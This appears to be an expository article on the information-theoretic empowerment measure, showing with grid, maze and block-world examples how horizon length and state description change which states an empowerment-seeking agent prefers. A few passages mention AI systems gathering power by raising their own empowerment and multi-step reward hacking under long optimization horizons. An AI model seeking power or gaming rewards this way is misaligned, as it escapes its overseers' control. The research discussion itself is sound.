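# How time horizon and state description change what an empowerment objective recommends

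## What empowerment measures and what must be chosen first

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a person or a computer program. Empowerment is zero when every action has the same result, and it grows with the number of different results the agent can reliably bring about. The idea began as a theory of how organisms might choose what to do when they have no particular task. Some researchers now propose empowerment, or a related measure, as an objective for AI systems that serve people, because a machine can protect or expand a person's options without knowing how the person wants to use them.

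The term "empowerment" dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, objected to the usual way of building adaptive systems, in which a designer writes a new utility function (a rule that ranks situations from worse to better) for each task. They wanted a single function that would suit any organism or robot, and that the organism could work out from its near surroundings. They noticed that several familiar measures of success amount to counting options. Othello players should seek positions with many legal moves, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, added the evolutionary argument that deaths in a small population give too little feedback to equip an animal for every situation, and that a general drive towards options might make up for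 this.

They summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The opening condition matters because an agent that maximizes empowerment will not pursue a goal set by someone else if reaching it leaves the agent with few options, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introductory survey.

### Two buttons and a lamp

Suppose a room has two buttons and a lamp. The left button turns the lamp red, the right one turns it green, and an observer sees only the lamp. If someone presses each button half the time, the observer learns from the colour which of two equally likely buttons was pressed, which is one bit of information. This bit is the mutual information between button and colour, which is the average amount by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

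Mutual information depends on habit. If the person presses left nine times out of ten, the observer could usually guess the colour, so seeing it conveys only about 0.47 bits on average, even though the wiring and the person's options haven't changed. Channel capacity doesn't depend on habit, because it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could produce. Here it is one bit. If both buttons were wired to red, the capacity would be zero. If the lamp showed the wrong colour one time in ten, the capacity would be about 0.53 bits, because the person would still have two buttons but less influence over the colour.

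*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a case where the difference is large. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses evenly among all 100, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit, which suggests that it has almost no influence. The capacity is one bit, which is correct because the agent can choose either outcome.

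### The n-step definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to a later state of the world. For a sequence of n actions starting in state s, the definition reads:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | S₀ = s)

Here I is mutual information, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and p(a) assigns a probability to every possible sequence of n actions. The maximum is over all such assignments. In the 2005 papers, the channel's output is the reading of the agent's own sensor, so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count.

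In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps. Mutual information is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions. Because the actions determine the outcome, the second term is zero and only H(S) remains. With k reachable outcomes, H(S) has a maximum of log₂ k, which occurs when all of them are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by taking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing evenly among those sequences.

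An agent on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell. For example, moving left then right, moving right then left, and staying put twice all leave it where it started. The 25 sequences reach only 13 distinct cells (the starting cell, the four next to it and eight that are two moves away), so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, about 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues give the general count for n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

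On a grid without edges or obstacles, every cell has the same score, so the measure gives the agent no reason to go anywhere. Scores differ only when walls, objects or hazards make more outcomes reachable from some cells than from others. When outcomes are uncertain, counting them is not enough, and an iterative procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. Raising 2 to the power of the score still gives an effective number of distinguishable outcomes.

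### Scoring a state and acting on the score

The definition uses random choice to score a state, not to predict behaviour. To score a grid cell at n = 2, we imagine an agent that chooses each of 13 destinations with equal probability. An agent that seeks high empowerment need not move randomly, but it needs a further rule for turning scores into actions.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, supplied such a rule for a classic control problem, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. They computed 10-step empowerment for each state of the pole, with the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes as inputs and the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins, as the output. The agent then chose the push whose next state had the higher expected empowerment. It balanced the pole, although nothing in the set-up referred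 to balancing.

However, a pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored about 0.07 bits more than an upright, motionless one. An experimenter can place the system in such a state, but the agent cannot reach it through its own pushes in a sustained run. A map of scores therefore does not fully show what an agent following it will do.

The experiment also involves two lengths of time that are easy to confuse. Empowerment is measured over ten steps, but the agent chooses each push by comparing only the states one step away. Klyubin and colleagues therefore describe the look-ahead of the whole policy as 1 + 10 steps. The horizon proper is the number of steps over which empowerment is measured, while the planning horizon is the number of steps over which the agent plans to increase it. The planning horizon can be much longer or shorter than the horizon proper.

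In a long corridor, one cell wide, that opens into a hall, a corridor cell has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 3 (forward, back, stay), and a cell in the middle of the hall has log₂ 5. An agent halfway down the corridor that compares only neighbouring cells finds them all equal and has no reason to move. If it uses the same measure but a planning horizon that extends to the hall, it walks there. The phrase "short horizon" is therefore ambiguous, because it can refer to the horizon of the empowerment measure or to the planning horizon. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares scores at a single state, but notes that a deployed AI system's objective would add up scores over all the states that the system's behaviour leads to, which can change how that behaviour rates.

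### Whose empowerment

Everything so far concerns an agent that raises its own empowerment. That would be a worrying objective for an AI system, since it amounts to gathering power. The proposals for AI systems that serve people instead start the channel at the person's actions, and measure how much the person's choices can affect later states, given how the machine behaves. In the formula that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the robot's behaviour becomes part of the environment that the person's actions pass through. The robot raises the person's empowerment by unlocking a door and lowers it by standing in the doorway, even if the person never meant to go through.

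*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained on this principle. The assistant completes code that a language model can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline assistant 78% of the time. The training uses predictability as a stand-in for channel capacity, which it does not calculate. Under certain assumptions, this gives an approximate upper bound on the empowerment of a completion, so the result supports the general idea of stopping at decision points more than it supports the exact formula.

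Measuring the person's empowerment instead of the machine's also raises problems that don't arise for a lone agent on a grid. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), channel capacity leaves out the limits of human reasoning, whether people attain their goals, and how to combine the scores of several people. For example, it counts an option in full even if the person would never find it. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a different measure, goal-attainment power, which reflects how many goals a person could reach and how reliably.

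### What the formula leaves open

The definition of empowerment does not fix the horizon n, so designers must choose it. With a horizon of n steps, a cliff or a treasure n + 1 steps away has no effect on the score. Some versions replace this sharp cut-off with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of the future at each step. Designers must also choose the list of actions. The grid agent's designers gave it five moves, but they could have allowed diagonal moves or treated a whole walk across the room as one action.

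The state representation, meaning the description of the world that fixes which outcomes count as different, is an equally free choice. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results are the same if only the page showing at the end counts, but they differ if what the reader sees and feels along the way counts too. Klyubin and colleagues chose to count whatever the agent's sensors register, which makes the score depend on the quality of the sensors. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that sensing is a bottleneck for empowerment over observations, which equals empowerment over the underlying states only if the observations distinguish the relevant states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of representation explicit with a "sensor" in the formula that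 selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

One can also count whole paths instead of end points, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. On the open grid, this raises the number of two-step outcomes from 13 to 25, because paths such as left-then-right and right-then-left end in the same cell but pass through different ones.

The analyst must also choose whether the agent can respond to feedback. The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions in advance and carries them out without responding to what it observes. In a closed-loop version, later actions may depend on earlier observations. This requires a different formula because mutual information is symmetric, so once actions respond to observations, it also includes the world's influence on the agent. Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 closed-loop version uses directed information, which takes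 the observations in order and adds up how much information the actions so far provide about each one beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents these two definitions alongside a third, from *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025). The third is more flexible, letting the analyst pick any window of actions and any window of observations.

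Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a world where feedback reverses the recommendation. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe moves on one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap it seldom escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing its position soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low and falls as the action sequences get longer, and an agent guided by it stays in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and its closed-loop empowerment there grows quadratically with the number of steps.

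The effect also appears without traps. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, where random pushes knocked the agent off course, Gregor and colleagues estimated that an agent could reliably reach about 46 different places in 25 steps with feedback and about 5 without it. These figures come from trained agents and are not exact capacities, but the gap is too wide to attribute to training. An open-loop score would rate most of a city as deadly because it ignores that people watch the traffic as they cross busy streets. The closed-loop version is therefore more sensible for scoring a person's options, but it is harder to compute, which is why much of the experimental work uses the open-loop version.

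Salge and colleagues say the formalism should keep the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters", but they also say that choices about how to apply it can affect the outcome. Researchers have often made these choices by looking at the result. For each of their control problems, Jung and colleagues informally looked for the shortest look-ahead that produced the desired effect, and they report that they knew no way except trial and error to set the horizon, the step length and the amount of noise. Choosing this way is reasonable when everyone knows what success looks like, such as a bicycle that stays upright. It is much less helpful to a designer who turned to empowerment because nobody can say what the people concerned will want.

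The choice of settings matters only if reasonable settings recommend different actions. The number of bits nearly always changes with the horizon n, but an agent will make the same choices as long as the settings rank the available states in the same order. Jung and colleagues give an example with only three states and two actions in which that order changes. In one state, the agent's actions make no difference at any horizon. A second state offers two effective choices at every horizon. The third offers 1.71 effective choices at one step and 2.17 at two steps, so it moves from below the second state to above it.

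## How the number of steps changes which states score highest

On a grid where every move works as intended and the agent can also stay put, a cell's n-step score depends only on how many cells lie within n steps of it. This number grows faster with n around some cells than around others, so a cell with many others close by can score highest at a short horizon but be outscored at a longer one.

### One maze at four horizons

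In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues mapped these scores for a 10-by-10 maze. Walls separate some neighbouring cells, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The agent's sensor reports which cell it is in. The last column of the table converts the scores back into numbers of cells.

| Horizon | Lowest score | Highest score | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
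| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

With a one-step horizon, only the walls that touch a cell affect its score. A dead end scores 1 bit because the agent can leave or stay, and a cell with no walls scores 2.32 bits wherever it is in the maze. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a small room can score the same as one in an open field if the walls are just beyond its next move. Jung and colleagues say that one step is usually too short for the scores to mean much in practice.

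At five steps, the high-scoring cells are central ones with passages to many parts of the maze. The best cell reaches 46 cells, compared with 61 on an open grid, and the worst reaches only 11. A dead end and a junction differ by only a few reachable cells at one step, but can differ by dozens at five.

Klyubin and colleagues compared the ten-step scores with a standard measure of how well placed a cell is, the average length of the shortest routes from it to all the others. This average ranges from about 6 to about 16 steps, and cells with lower averages tended to have higher scores. The ten-step score has the advantage of requiring only the part of the maze within ten steps, whereas the average requires a map of the whole maze. For central cells, though, that part is most of the maze, since the best cell reaches 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps.

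### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, each of which locks behind the agent. Door A leads to the centre of a closed room of 3 by 3 cells. Door B leads to the closed end of a corridor 1 cell wide and 5 cells long. The corridor opens into the middle of one side of a hall 11 cells wide and 5 cells deep.

Behind door A, the agent can reach all nine cells in two steps and can never reach any more. Its score is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, at every horizon from two steps upwards. Behind door B, the agent can reach only three corridor cells in two steps, which gives 1.58 bits. At six steps the two places score the same, because the agent behind door B can reach the five corridor cells and four cells of the hall. At seven steps it can reach 14 cells, and at ten steps 40, which gives 5.32 bits. An agent that maximizes its score takes door A if its horizon is five steps or fewer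 and door B if it is seven or more.

Both choices follow from correct calculations. The small room is better for an agent that will need its options almost at once, and the corridor is better for one that has time to walk to the hall. The horizon therefore acts as an assumption about when the agent will need its options. The ten-step score also does not reflect how little choice the agent has on the way to the hall. For the first few steps behind door B, the agent can only go forwards, go back or wait.

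### Saturation

Although a longer horizon can reveal more of the world, a very long one can erase the differences between states' scores. The two most distant cells in the corridor and hall behind door B are 14 steps apart. With a horizon of 14 steps or more, the agent can therefore reach all 60 cells from any of them, so every cell scores 5.91 bits, whether it is in the middle of the hall or at the dead end of the corridor.

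The maze has the same problem. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so no two cells in a connected maze of 100 cells can be more than 99 steps apart. At 100 steps every cell reaches every other, they all score log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, and the measure gives the agent no guidance about where to go. This is saturation. Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one situation to another. They conclude that the measure is useful only when the agent's powers of acting and sensing are limited. (Very detailed sensing can also flatten the scores, for a reason that has to do with the state representation.)

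The scores saturate gradually. In the maze, the gap between the best and worst cells is 1.32 bits at one step, 2.12 at two, 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten, and it must reach zero by 99 steps. An agent that knows the exact scores can follow even a tiny difference, but if an agent has to estimate them, its errors will become larger than the differences before the scores become equal.

A world is sure to saturate if it has a finite number of distinguishable states and the agent can wait, can get from any state to any other, and has actions that work reliably. A world that lacks one of these features may not saturate.

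The room behind door A and the hall behind door B never score the same, however long the horizon, because the doors are one-way and no other route connects the two. Suppose the agent may also wait in the lobby, a single cell in front of the doors. At horizons of 15 steps or more, the lobby scores log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits, because the agent can still reach the lobby, the nine cells of the room and the 60 cells behind door B. The corridor and hall stay at 5.91 bits and the room at 3.17. Long horizons thus remove differences between places the agent can move between freely, but not differences that come from irreversible steps. An agent that only maximized this score would stay in the lobby forever and never use the options it kept open.

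**Absorbing states** are states that an agent cannot leave, such as death. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero at every horizon. In their example, adding a predator to the maze would change the empowerment scores but not each cell's average distance to the other cells.

If danger is constant, a longer horizon can lower scores instead of levelling them. Suppose that an agent on an open grid has a 5% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. Its final position reveals its choice if it survives, and its death reveals nothing, so its n-step score is the chance of survival multiplied by the score it would have without the danger:

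Eₙ = 0.95ⁿ × log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

The open grid's score is 4.59 bits at five steps, peaks at about 4.76 bits at seven or eight, and falls to 3.48 bits at 20 steps and 0.95 bits at 50. At 23 or more steps, the closed room of nine cells scores higher than the open grid if the room is safe.

Whether an early delay still affects scores at long horizons depends on how fast the number of reachable states grows. On an endless grid, that number grows without limit, but the scores of two agents can still converge. Suppose one agent can set off at once and another has to wait five steps for a gate to open. Within ten steps they can reach 221 and 61 cells, a gap of 1.86 bits. Within 100 steps they can reach 20,201 and 18,241 cells, and the gap is only 0.15 bits. If the number of reachable states instead doubled at every step, as it might when each choice opens up new choices, the five-step delay would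 lower the second agent's score by five bits at every horizon after the gate opens.

### Local scores and global position

In the maze, ten-step scores agreed with average distance, which raised the question of whether a local score can generally stand in for a global one. *On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) tested this with closeness centrality, a measure from network analysis. A state's closeness centrality is the inverse of the sum of its shortest distances to all other states, so a state that is close to all the others scores high.

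Their first world was a grid with a box that the agent could push. Each state consists of the agent's and the box's positions, so pushing the box lets the agent reach states it could not reach by walking alone. They started the agent on top of the box, followed every possible sequence of 30 moves, and obtained a network of 419,121 states. They then compared closeness centrality with empowerment at three, five and seven steps. Where the agent could reach the box within the horizon, both measures rose as the agent got closer to it, and they correlated strongly.

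The relation between closeness centrality and empowerment broke down when the box lay beyond the horizon, because closeness centrality still varied with the distance to the box but empowerment was constant. For the same kind of world, Klyubin and colleagues reported that at five steps, every cell more than five cells from the box scores 5.93 bits, the same as if there were no box, while the highest score near the box is 7.79 bits. An agent ten cells away that compares neighbouring cells therefore has no reason to walk towards the only object that would increase its empowerment.

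Anthony and colleagues also built a scale-free network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. They added nodes one at a time and linked each to three existing ones, with a preference for those that already had many links. Among the most central nodes, two-step empowerment correlated well with closeness centrality, and three-step empowerment correlated better. As the horizon rose towards seven steps, the correlation weakened because the central nodes could reach almost the whole network and their empowerment approached its maximum. Saturation depends on the length of the horizon relative to the distances in the world, so a few steps can come close to saturating this network while ten steps do not saturate a maze of 100 cells.

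*Linking the Network Centrality Measures* (2021) helps explain why such short horizons worked. It derives an approximate rule that the inverse of closeness is linear in the logarithm of a node's number of links. On a network, this logarithm is almost the same as one-step empowerment, which is the logarithm of the number of links, or of one more than that number if the agent can also stay put. The derivation approximates the network by a tree of shortest paths. Paths from every node soon branch out at roughly the same rate, so a node with more links reaches the others in fewer steps on average. The rule worked well on several kinds of random network, including the kind that Anthony and colleagues built, and on a range of real ones. There is less reason to expect it to hold in a maze, where no cell has more than four neighbours and a well-connected cell can sit in a remote corner.

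Based on the box, Salge and colleagues similarly suggest that a local score can predict global position only if the world is fairly uniform. They note that separate "pockets" with different local rules would make the prediction fail. When they wrote, nobody had worked out in general which worlds allow such predictions.

### Looking for the right number of steps

As a practical rule, Anthony and colleagues proposed that an agent in an unfamiliar world start with the lowest n and raise it one step at a time until the scores differ. This avoids saturation and saves computation, which grows quickly with n. However, the first horizon at which the scores differ may give poor guidance. The scores for the places behind the two doors already differ at one step, so an agent following the rule would choose the small room and never learn about the hall.

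They also suggested that each world has a suitable value of n, large enough to take in distant features but small enough that the agent can't reach everything. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They mapped a grid world at 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and found that the 32-step map was mostly uniform. They then trained agents to seek high-scoring cells before giving them any task. Afterwards, they retrained the agents to reach a particular goal cell and repeated this for every possible goal, with 835 runs in total for each learning method they pre-trained this way.

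The agents learned to reach their goals faster than agents that had started from scratch, but the benefit shrank when the horizon was short, and performance also got worse when it was too long. Schneider and colleagues infer that the best n depends on the environment. They compared horizons in only one grid world with one simple learning method, so their results show that an intermediate horizon was best there, but not how the best value changes between worlds. They also judged each horizon by how quickly agents later reached goals, with each cell being the goal equally often, so a different horizon could be best for a different set of tasks.

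### Doorways and the meaning of "central"

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed number of steps with a discount factor, which here is the chance that the agent continues for another step before an observer checks where it is. At a discount factor of 0.5, the check comes after one step on average, and at 0.95 it comes after 19. The paper also uses a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which the agent chooses a "skill", or rule of behaviour, instead of a fixed sequence of moves.

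One experiment compared two 8 by 8 grids, each divided by a wall with a single opening, which was in the middle of the wall in one grid and at the corner in the other. With the opening in the middle, the highest scores were at the opening even when the discount factor was 0.5. With the opening at the corner, a discount factor of 0.5 put the highest scores at the centres of the two areas on either side of the wall, and raising it to 0.95 moved them to the opening. In that second grid, an agent guided by the shorter horizon would therefore settle in the centre of one area, while an agent guided by the longer horizon would go to the opening.

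Ji and colleagues explain the appeal of doorways in terms of the time it takes to reach a destination. Suppose an agent restarts from the same state until an attempt ends in a particular cell. One attempt in 20 succeeds if it picks a skill at random each time, and one in ten if it always uses a suitable skill. Committing to that skill halves the expected number of attempts, which is a reduction of one bit. They proved that when the agent has the best possible set of skills, empowerment equals this reduction in bits, averaged over skills and the places where they end.

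In a doorway between two rooms, the choice between left and right matters for almost every destination, so committing to a skill saves a lot. In the far corner of one room, the skills that lead to the other room all begin with the same walk. Doorways therefore plausibly score high at long horizons, but the equation holds for every state, so it does not prove that a doorway always scores highest. The evidence for doorways comes from the two grids, where the scores are approximate because Ji and colleagues searched a sample of possible skills, which gives a lower bound on each score.

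Their main theorem says what "central" means for empowerment. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q), which measures in bits how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q. It is the average of log₂(p/q) over the outcomes that p produces. Let P(s) be the set of all distributions over future states that the agent can bring about from state s by behaving in one way or another. Then:

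E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q)

The procedure is like drawing the smallest circle around a set of points. Each point is a future that the agent can bring about, the centre q is the distribution that minimises the distance to the farthest point, and the radius is the empowerment of s. In a deterministic world where the agent can reach any of k states, the best q gives each state a probability of 1/k. Each outcome is then log₂ k bits from q, so the empowerment of s is log₂ k bits, which is the counting rule.

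A state is therefore central in this sense when the futures the agent can reach from it are widely spread, wherever the state lies on the map. The theorem confirms the old suspicion that empowerment measures a kind of centrality. Unlike closeness centrality, this kind also makes sense when outcomes are uncertain or states are continuous. The set P(s) depends on the discount factor, so the central states at 0.5 and 0.95 can differ, as they do in the grid with the corner opening. The theorem holds at both values, so it does not determine which horizon to use.

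Another of their experiments distinguishes this kind of centrality from physical position. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5-by-5 grid, and a key lies at the top. The agent needs the key to enter the areas on either side. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent walks up the hallway through the middle cell, picks up the key and returns to the middle cell. It stops there only on the second visit, because the cell offers many more distinguishable futures once the agent has the key.

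## Do short horizons favour caution and long horizons intervention?

An agent that walks to fetch a key gains nothing until it has the key. Many useful changes to the world follow this pattern. A city closes a road for months to widen it, and a student earns little for years to have more careers to choose from. The pattern suggests that an agent with a short horizon will favour caution, leaving things alone to keep the options it already has, while an agent with a long horizon will favour intervention, acting to change the world in a lasting way.

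The rule has three premises. Interventions reduce the agent's options at first, their gains arrive later, and n-step empowerment counts only the states the agent could be in at the end of the window. If all three hold, lengthening the window adds the later gains to the score and removes the initial loss of options from it.

Salge and colleagues note in their introductory survey that longer action sequences usually have a bigger effect on the environment, which fits the rule. *MONA* (2025), an AI safety paper that proposes a training method with a deliberately short horizon, similarly states as a general rule that a longer optimization horizon produces a more powerful system with more potential for multi-step reward hacking (earning a high reward through a series of steps the designers did not want). This rule concerns a planning horizon rather than the horizon of an empowerment measure, and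 even a short planning horizon does not protect against harm that the system can do in a single step.

### An intervention that pays off after five steps

Suppose an agent can reach 16 states if it leaves a wall standing, which gives a score of 4 bits at every horizon. If it knocks the wall down, rubble limits it to 4 states (2 bits) for the next five steps, and after that it can reach 64 states (6 bits). An agent that maximises this score leaves the wall standing if its horizon is five steps or fewer and knocks it down if its horizon is longer.

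As with the corridor behind door B, the five steps with few options do not lower the score at the longer horizon. The score would still be 6 bits if the rubble kept the agent from moving at all until the sixth step.

Now suppose the wall may collapse on the agent and leave it with no options for good. If the agent maximizes its expected score, as the pole balancer did, and the chance of collapse is p, it knocks the wall down when

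(1 − p) × 6 > 4, which means p < 1/3.

An agent with a long horizon would therefore accept a 30% chance of permanent helplessness in return for four times as many reachable states. Without the logarithm in the definition, it would take even greater risks. If it maximized the expected number of states instead of the expected number of bits, it would accept any chance of permanent helplessness below about 76%.

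The figure of 1/3 holds only if the safe option is worth 4 bits at every horizon. In most of the grid worlds described so far, an agent that leaves things alone can also reach more states when it has more time. Suppose success always multiplies the number of reachable states by four, which adds 2 bits, and leaving the wall alone is worth B bits. The agent then accepts any chance of collapse below 2/(B + 2), which is 1/3 when B is 4 and 1/10 when B is 18. A longer horizon can therefore make an agent less willing to risk a collapse, because it has more to lose.

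### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Experiments in a block world modelled on the computer game Minecraft give the rule some support. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) placed an agent in a world 3 cells wide, 3 deep and 10 high, with earth in the lower half. The agent's 12 actions let it move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six adjacent cells, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could climb one block at a time, and it fell if nothing was beneath it.

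At each turn, the agent estimated the 15-step empowerment of the state each action would lead to, and took the action with the highest estimate. An exact count would have required checking 12¹⁵ (about 15 million billion) action sequences, so the agent tried 10,000 random ones and counted the different locations where they ended. After about 100 steps, it had built something like a staircase, which gave it access to the upper levels. An agent that acted at random left the earth almost untouched, so the staircase was not a by-product of moving blocks about.

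In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) then compared three agents with different bodies in a slightly lower world, again with a horizon of 15 steps but with 1,000 sampled sequences. Each agent took 1,000 actions. The climbing agent dug down, then used the blocks to build stairs. The flying agent, for which blocks are only obstacles, cleared a shaft through the middle of the earth and often left the corners standing. The agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of any hole it dug.

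All three had the same horizon, so it cannot explain why two of them rebuilt the world and one left it alone. They behaved differently because their bodies differed in what they could undo. The non-climber's score counts many underground cells as reachable because the agent could dig down to them, even though an agent that follows the score will almost never go there. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started.

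Rebuilding can also serve one agent at the expense of another. Salge and colleagues estimated how much empowerment each kind of agent would have if it took over in a world that another had built. Climbers would have more empowerment than fliers in the climber's world, but less in the flier's world.

These experiments do not test whether a long horizon causes intervention, because Salge and colleagues never varied the horizon. It is also not clear that the agents had to accept a loss for a later gain. In another experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two, and any agent next to lava died. Within 50 turns, the agent had typically fetched a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. The agent compared only the states one action away, so it did not plan the bridge. It picked up the block because carrying one raised its 15-step score, and it placed the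 block because that raised the score again. Such an agent can complete an intervention if each stage raises its score, but a stage that lowers the score will stop it unless sampling errors make it take that step anyway.

Sampling also shortened the horizon in practice. If one random sequence in 10,000 ends at a certain location, a sample of 1,000 sequences has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore often missed places at the edge of the 15-step horizon, which only a few exact sequences reach. Salge and colleagues considered this an advantage because the agent responded more to nearby threats than to distant ones.

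In the last experiment, lava spread across the surface from one corner, advancing every five turns. The agents mostly ignored it until it began to restrict their movements. Most then put down a block and stood on it as an island. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or held the lava back with a dam and a trench. No agent died in any of the roughly 50 trials. The agents that dug caves came closest to showing an early loss and a later gain. Their scores fell very low when they dropped into the hole, then rose above those of the agents on islands as they dug tunnels. However, the lava was also lowering the score for staying on the surface, so the fall does not show that they gave up a good position for a better one.

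Spreading lava also means that caution can require action. A short horizon favours inaction only where the environment would stay the same if left alone. Suppose that, in the wall example, lava will reduce the 16 states to one after two steps unless the agent knocks the wall down. At a horizon of three steps, doing nothing scores zero and knocking down the wall scores 2 bits. The agent therefore intervenes, although the 64 states are still beyond its horizon.

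### A longer forecast that leaves the box alone

The rule fails outright in a box-pushing experiment. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv wanted to replace the sharp cut-off at n steps with something closer to how people play games. They assumed that a player works out a few moves exactly and has only a rough idea of what could follow. Their soft-horizon empowerment therefore splits the horizon into n steps that the player will carry out and a forecast over m further steps.

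The method takes each n-step sequence a and extends it with every possible continuation b of m steps. Averaging over the continuations gives the spread of futures that a leads to:

p(sₙ₊ₘ | a) = average over b of p(sₙ₊ₘ | a, b)

Anthony and colleagues group sequences with overlapping futures into what they call strategies. The designer sets the number of strategies, and from each one the method picks the sequence whose continuations together contribute most to the channel capacity over all n + m steps. The method therefore favours sequences that lead somewhere with many distinct futures still available.

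The test used a room with a box in front of its only visible doorway. The player had no goal. It could move in four directions and push the box but not pull it. It chose two of the 256 possible four-step sequences (n = 4). With a three-step forecast, 95.3% of the sequences chosen over 1,000 runs either cleared the doorway by pushing the box to one side or pushed the box into it. The rest had nearly the same results, but left the player one cell further from the box.

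Anthony and colleagues then lengthened the forecast from three steps to five. Now 92.7% of the chosen sequences left the box where it was, with the player in the cell below it. The player could reach 38 states (5.25 bits) from there, compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the doorway to either side. The longer forecast led the player to keep both sides available instead of committing to one.

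The two extra steps probably made this difference because they let the forecast include what happens after a push. From the cell below the box, the player needs three moves to push it sideways: one to the side, one up and one against the box. A three-step forecast therefore ends with the push. A five-step forecast includes two more moves, in which pushing left and pushing right can each lead to further outcomes, and a player below the box can reach both sets.

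The wall example gives the same reversal if the agent can delay knocking the wall down, instead of having to choose between doing it now and never doing it. Assume that none of the 64 new states overlaps with the 16 old ones. At a horizon of six steps, an agent that has waited can reach the 16 old states and at most the 4 lean ones, so knocking the wall down at once scores higher. At seven steps or more, an agent that has waited still has time to knock the wall down and reach the new states. It can therefore reach at least 80 states, or 6.32 bits, while an agent that has already knocked the wall down can reach only 64. The objective recommends leaving the wall at five steps, knocking it down at six, and leaving it again from seven onwards.

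An agent that follows the score at each step makes the same comparison after every delay, so at a horizon of seven or more it never knocks the wall down, just as the agent in the lobby never goes through either door. If it could rebuild the wall, the advantage of waiting would shrink as the horizon grew, and the scores would saturate at a long enough horizon.

A short horizon can even favour an irreversible step. In another of Anthony and colleagues' grids, the player started on top of a wall between two rooms and could drop into either room but not climb back. With n and m both at 2, soft-horizon empowerment never chose to stay on the wall, and picked the two rooms about equally often. A simple count of reachable cells would not favour leaving, since the player can reach nine cells in two steps whether it stays on the wall or moves two cells into a room. Over three steps, the count would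 favour staying if the rooms are large enough, because the player could reach 19 cells from the wall and 16 from inside a room.

In a more complicated puzzle, a long horizon supported both intervention and caution. Three boxes stood in small side rooms, and a wrong push would trap a box permanently. The player chose four sequences of 14 steps, with a forecast of five steps. It had about 268 million sequences to choose from, and only 13 of them fully retrieved a box. Over 100 runs, it retrieved at least two boxes 58% of the time and all three 35% of the time. It least often retrieved the box that could not pass its doorway within 14 steps. With a much shorter horizon, it could not have told a push that frees a box from one that traps it.

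### Dead ends that count as options

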